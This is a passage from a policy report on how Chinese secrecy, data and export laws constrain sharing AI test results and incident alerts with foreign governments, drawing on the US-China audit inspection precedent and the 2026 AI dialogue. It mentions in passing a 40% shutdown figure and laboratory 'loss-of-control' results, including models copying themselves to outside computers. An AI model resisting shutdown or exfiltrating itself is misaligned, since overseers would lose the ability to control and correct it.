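Commercial interest explains more of the pattern. Z.ai's warning advertised a skill that customers want, and the overall verdict on DeepSeek's model was fairly reassuring. According to Asia Society, Chinese laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so a frightening result could drive away foreign customers. But DeepSeek accepted the risk of a bad result by giving up the right to veto Concordia's findings, and the 40% shutdown figure is unlikely to attract customers. Foreign customers may also start to demand this kind of evidence, which would give companies a commercial reason to disclose more.

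Many results are probably missing because nobody ran the tests. Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules. Regulators have mostly concentrated on political content and information security, and a company that tests whether its chatbot avoids forbidden topics may have no findings about pathogens to share. Several people in the industry blamed American chip controls for leaving too little computing power for safety tests. They have an obvious interest in looser controls. A basic set of safety tests also takes far less computing power than training a large model, so a shortage better explains shallow tests than a complete absence of tests.

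Chinese companies also have no general duty to publish dangerous results. American and European rules seem to have encouraged disclosure elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Mistral had not, so a deadline alone does not ensure disclosure. None of the three Chinese companies had taken a public position on the EU's code of practice for large models, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act.

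Finally, a Chinese developer may have no foreign government it can trust with bad news. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese AI models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers later had to remove at public expense. Its report includes an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyberspace force. Zhipu denies American allegations of military ties, but it might reasonably fear that Congress would use a confidential warning about a model's hacking capabilities as evidence against it. The distrust extends beyond blacklisted companies, since Chinese experts told Asia Society they doubted the United States would honour AI agreements.

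This distrust can explain why Chinese developers are silent towards Washington better than it can explain why they are silent towards everyone. The company in Case A wants to warn the UK AI Security Institute, and other governments are less hostile to Chinese developers than the US Congress is. The EU's AI Office chose Concordia as one of 20 organisations to attend a 2026 workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators, which shows that a Chinese evaluator can gain some standing abroad. But if the AI Office later asked that evaluator for data stored in China, the blocking rules would probably apply.

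The lack of tests and of a duty to disclose is probably enough to explain most of the gaps in published test scores, and secrecy law adds little. But legal risk, commercial caution and distrust would each keep a company from sharing detailed incident logs or private warnings about unreleased models, so its silence can't show which of them mattered. A better test would be to remove one obstacle, for example by giving companies an officially approved recipient, and see whether they begin to share this information.

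## What an agreement between governments changes

The Chinese government could approve a foreign recipient for AI risk information from its developers and laboratories without rewriting most of the relevant laws. Few of these laws forbid sharing outright, and most require permission from a state body. The state can grant that permission for a single case, in a general rule, or through an agreement with another government.

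### Legal routes for official sharing

The routes differ in what they require:

| Law | Route abroad | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law, Article 37 | Disclosure to a foreign party under "relevant state provisions" | The classifier's consent and a confidentiality agreement |
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Foreign authorities' requests, under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity | Approval from a competent Chinese authority |
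| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 38 | Exports on the conditions that a treaty or international agreement sets | An agreement that contains such conditions |
| 2018 criminal assistance law | Evidence for foreign criminal cases | A formal request, which China can refuse on security grounds |
| Securities Law, Article 177 | Cooperation between securities regulators | Consent from the Chinese regulator and other departments concerned |

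The Securities Law is the most useful model for AI. Article 177 bars companies from sending securities documents abroad without consent, but it also authorises the securities regulator to arrange cooperation with its foreign counterparts. No Chinese law seems to give the CAC or any other agency an equally explicit power to exchange AI test results.

China's 1990 law on concluding treaties requires the Standing Committee to ratify any agreement that departs from an existing law. Ministries can make agreements in their own fields without ratification, but only within what the law already allows. A joint political statement has even less legal force. A laboratory employee who sent a classified result to Washington, citing the leaders' promise at a summit to cooperate, would still be breaking the State Secrets Law.

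Unlike the engineers, a ministry that classified the result already has the power to release it. It mainly lacks assurance that its superiors want it to use that power. A political statement from the top leader could be enough to provide that assurance, though it would help engineers very little.

### The dispute over audit papers

The best precedent comes from company audits. Since 2002, American law has required the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States, wherever those auditors work. For well over a decade, China refused to let the board inspect audit papers held there. A 2009 rule from China's securities regulator, secrecy administration and archives administration required the papers to stay in the country and foreign inspectors to rely mainly on Chinese regulators' findings. Chinese officials argued that the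 papers, some of which concerned state-owned banks and oil companies, could contain state secrets. A 2013 memorandum let the board request papers for particular investigations, but not for routine inspections.

Congress increased the pressure on China to allow audit inspections in December 2020, after an accounting fraud at the Chinese coffee chain Luckin. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act required the US securities regulator to ban trading in a company's shares if the US audit oversight board could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. A year later, the board determined that Chinese authorities were preventing it from inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. About 200 companies could have lost their US listings from 2024.

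On 26 August 2022, the board signed a Statement of Protocol with the China Securities Regulatory Commission and the finance ministry. The full text does not seem to be public, and the two sides described it differently:

| Subject | The American board's account | The Chinese regulator's account |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of audits | The board alone chooses, without consulting Chinese authorities | The two sides coordinate their plans in advance |
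| Papers | Inspectors see complete papers and keep what they need | Inspectors get the papers through Chinese regulators |
| Interviews | The board has direct access to the auditors' staff | Chinese officials take part and assist |
| Sensitive information | Inspectors may view some items, such as personal data, but not take copies | Special procedures apply to personal and other specific data |

Both accounts can be true if the board chose the audits and Chinese officials then handed over the papers and sat in on the interviews. Each government could tell its public that it had kept its main principle.

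### The first inspections and the new secrecy rules

More than 30 of the board's staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong between September and November 2022. They examined eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, including audits of state-owned companies. On 15 December the board announced that it had obtained complete access, and withdrew its determination.

According to the board's reports of May 2023, all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits had serious deficiencies, meaning the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In November 2023 the board fined three Chinese firms and several of their staff a total of $7.9 million. China did not withdraw access in response, and the board does not seem to have reported obstruction since, so the arrangement is probably still working. Congress had also strengthened the threat behind the arrangement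 in December 2022, when it shortened the waiting period for a trading ban to two years.

China also revised its confidentiality rules. The securities regulator published a draft in April 2022, four months before the agreement. The final version, issued jointly with the finance ministry, the secrecy administration and the archives administration, took effect on 31 March 2023. It dropped the clause that made foreign regulators rely on Chinese inspections. They now work through a cross-border cooperation mechanism, and Chinese companies and auditors need official consent before cooperating with them. A company still needs approval to give anyone state secrets or work secrets, and audit papers produced in the mainland stay there unless the holder completes an approval procedure.

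The first inspections therefore took place while the 2009 ministry rule was still formally in force. The outdated rule did not prevent the inspections once the responsible Chinese regulators had agreed to cooperate and had legal authority to do so.

### Differences between audits and AI

The audit agreement shows that Chinese secrecy objections are negotiable, but it took unusual pressure to overcome them. If China had refused, its companies would have lost access to American investors. A Chinese AI developer that withholds a dangerous test result faces no comparable loss, except perhaps in Europe or California, where reporting duties apply.

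Beijing may also have reduced how much sensitive material the inspectors could see. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The board insisted it could still inspect their past audits, but it would have no right to inspect future ones. In AI, officials could similarly agree to discuss commercial models and leave out anything with a military connection.

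Another difference is speed, because an AI agent can do its damage within hours. The two sides took 20 months to reach an agreement after Congress passed the Act, and the papers described accounts that were already closed.

The view-only procedure is easier to replicate. American testers could read a model's dangerous outputs in a Chinese laboratory and leave without copies, which would ease worries about leaks. This arrangement would not fully solve the export control problem, because the Export Control Law treats giving controlled know-how to a foreigner as an export, even inside China.

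### Talks from Geneva to the Beijing summit

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society says the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, while the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China. The science ministry, the NDRC, the industry ministry and the CAC, China's main data and AI regulator, took part in supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

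Geopolitechs adds that China saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise relations, much like earlier talks on climate change. Disputes about other subjects could therefore disrupt any exchange of risk information. China suspended its climate talks with the United States in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan.

A Chinese statement in August 2024, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, indicated that the two governments would hold a second round of talks. That round did not take place under President Biden. Xiao (2026) complained in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that, by September 2026, more than two years had passed without official talks. Asia Society blames the lapse mainly on staffing, saying that neither delegation was backed by an institution with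 both technical skill and authority over frontier models.

Britain and China held a government dialogue on AI in 2025, co-chaired by Sun Xiaobo, the head of the arms control department at China's Foreign Ministry. A British channel would be the most relevant one for Case A, in which a company wants to warn the UK AI Security Institute, but the dialogue does not seem to have produced a public commitment to exchange test results or incident records.

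Presidents Trump and Xi "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government did not immediately issue a matching statement, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state groups and expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks.

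*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the first round took place in September, as part of trade talks in the United States. It was announced by China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which would have to approve the export of a test method. If the dialogue remains part of trade talks, the ministry will already be taking part. But either side could then trade safety information for tariff concessions.

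### The September 2026 agreement

After Xi's state visit to Washington, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the dialogue | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
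| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The two versions otherwise match closely, and both give little detail. A promise to "exchange views" does not commit the governments to exchange records or test results. The channel they agreed to establish is only a plan, and neither published sentence mentions Chinese secrecy or data law. No signed text seems to be public.

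*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), an American news report published the same day, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. These gaps remained two months later. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Best practices are general methods, and most would fall into Thurnherr's least sensitive tier. A week later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

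Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but no list of guardrails seems to have followed. In public, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. By early December the position seemed to be this:

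| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | None beyond "serious" |
| Which offices send and receive alerts? | None |
| How quickly must a government send an alert? | No deadline |
| Who may see the information, and for what purpose may they use it? | None |
| May companies or laboratories use the channel? | None |

Officials may have settled some of these points privately, but that does not help a Chinese laboratory decide whether its result belongs in the channel unless someone tells the laboratory. Unlike the International Health Regulations, the channel is also not known to impose a duty to report.

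### A voluntary channel for technical facts

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, had worked out a fairly detailed design before the September agreement. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by its researchers Elmgren and Koh, proposes a voluntary line that would carry only factual, technical information about incidents. The governments would not use it to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy, and they would handle clearly hostile acts by either state elsewhere.

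Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The definition would cover thieves spreading a stolen model or an out-of-control agent attacking power grids in several countries. It excludes problems that develop slowly.

Civilian agencies would run the proposed line because military channels between China and the United States have a poor record. The two countries' defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice for a call. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. One possible arrangement pairs the State Department and CAISI with China's Foreign Ministry and the CAC. Regular exchanges in quiet periods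 would keep the line working and get the staff used to each other.

This design only partly fits Chinese law. The CAC could approve a standard incident form in advance and check that each alert matches it. Leaving out blame and intelligence removes the material that security officials would most want to hold back. But China's data and export rules cover the technical facts most closely. An alert that explains how an agent broke in might include an undisclosed software flaw, protected network details or a restricted attack method. The vulnerability rules bind those who find and publish flaws but do not obviously bind a ministry, which is a good reason for the government to send the alert itself.

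Both sides also need to find out about incidents before they can report them to each other. Elmgren and Koh concede that domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but argue that waiting for it to mature would take too long. That is sensible for setting up the line, but the first alerts may contain little more than the news that something has gone wrong. Chinese law obstructs this kind of message least.

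*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a later IAPS proposal by Godek and Elmgren, adds a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, write notification procedures and review incidents. Its subgroups would include technical officials and people from industry. The body is modelled on a military consultation agreement that the two countries have long used for incidents at sea and in the air.

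### Who has the authority to speak

Asia Society doubts that either government can make such arrangements work with its present institutions, because of a gap between expertise and authority. Leaders can create a channel by announcing it, but a lasting process requires an agency that can judge a model, set a threshold for concern and commit the rest of the government to act.

China's Foreign Ministry relies on outside experts, many of them at Tsinghua University, to interpret technical findings, so it could pass on a laboratory's warning but would struggle to answer follow-up questions from American engineers. The CAC is better placed, since it assesses language models before release and reports to a party commission that includes Cai Qi, one of Xi's closest aides. Asia Society expects threat assessments from the CAC to reach the top leadership quickly. But the CAC's closeness to the party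 could also make its officials reluctant to tell foreigners anything that Xi has not yet approved.

Chinese experts can still have contact with foreign colleagues. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, two senior computer scientists, have joined Western colleagues in signing international statements on limits that AI should not cross. But they have no authority to negotiate, and signing a joint statement of principles does not authorize them to share unpublished results.

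The audit precedent offers a partial remedy for the gap. In that case, the two regulators agreed on the rules, and the board's own inspectors read the papers and questioned the auditors. Chinese and American officials could likewise agree in advance which findings technical staff may discuss, then let those staff talk with an official present. Someone in each government would still have to decide what to do about the answer.

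### American secrecy about AI evaluations

The United States also keeps some of its most important AI evaluations secret. The June 2026 executive order has national security agencies and CAISI develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The benchmark determines which models are powerful enough for a special review, and developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Asia Society reports that the benchmark is classified because its thresholds could reveal how the United States attacks and defends networks. A Chinese official could use the same argument to classify the cyber finding in Case A.

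The US nuclear weapons agency and the national laboratories have also tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private researcher produced it without government help. So a private American developer whose model revealed such a design would have less freedom to warn a foreign government than the Chinese company in Case A seems to have under the State Secrets Law.

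Less sensitive evaluations have also become harder to see. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluation reports while the government carried out the executive order. Asia Society, citing the Wall Street Journal's report of the pause, treats it as a sign of how contested CAISI's public role is. In April, the White House had forced out the centre's new head after four days in the job.

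These restrictions weaken the American case for Chinese openness, because a Chinese official who receives nothing from the classified benchmark can cite reciprocity as a reason to offer nothing comparable. The two systems still differ in that most private American developers can publish or share an unclassified result without asking which office must approve it, and several do so regularly.

Governments can also warn others of a danger while keeping secrets. When American intelligence agencies learn that someone intends to kill, seriously injure or kidnap a person, a 2015 directive requires them to warn the intended victim, even if that person is a foreigner, with some exceptions. US officials said they warned Iran before the Kerman bombing in January 2024 and Russia before the attack on a Moscow concert hall that March. In both cases they could give the warning without revealing how they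 knew. A Chinese ministry could do the same with an AI finding without a treaty.

### Case C with and without an agreement

In Case C, the ministry that holds the laboratory's loss-of-control results would have to take roughly these steps under the present rules before it told the US government:

1. It decides whether the results are classified. If they are, it declassifies a short summary or approves disclosure under the secrecy rules.
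2. It protects the companies. Article 38 of the Data Security Law requires state bodies to keep trade secrets that they learn in their work confidential, so the ministry should remove names and technical details or ask the companies for consent.
3. It clears the message with the Foreign Ministry, with whichever office runs the channel and, for a finding this sensitive, probably with the party leadership.
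4. It agrees with the American recipient on who may read the message and how they may use it.

None of these steps depends on the September agreement, and the ministry could complete them through an embassy. The agreement mainly helps with the third step, since officials can now cite their leader's decision when they ask for clearance. It does not yet help with the fourth, because no confidentiality terms are public. American officials could probably offer some protection, since their classification rules cover information a foreign government provides in confidence. They would find it harder to promise that the Commerce Department's export control office would never use the finding against the companies.

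The finding would also fall outside the definition of an incident that Elmgren and Koh propose, because the models misbehaved in a laboratory and nobody was hurt. If the governments adopt a similar definition, the ministry would have to raise the finding in the slower dialogue or wait until a model does the same thing outside the laboratory. The governments could close this gap with a list of test results that always justify an alert, with copying to outside computers at the top.

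A fuller agreement could make most of the four steps routine. The two governments would name the offices, agree on a short form and promise not to use its contents for sanctions or trade cases. China would then issue a rule authorising the ministry to release the form within a day or two, and companies would give their consent in future testing contracts. China would not have to change its secrecy and data laws, just as it did not have to change the Securities Law for the audit inspections.

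Even with an agreement between the two governments, a Chinese laboratory under a ministry contract could not contact the Americans on its own. Chinese auditors still need official consent before they cooperate with foreign inspectors, and the laboratory is unlikely to get more freedom than they have. Its staff would probably join a technical call only with an official present. If the laboratory were the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the United States would also face a difficulty, because it put the academy on an export blacklist in 2025.
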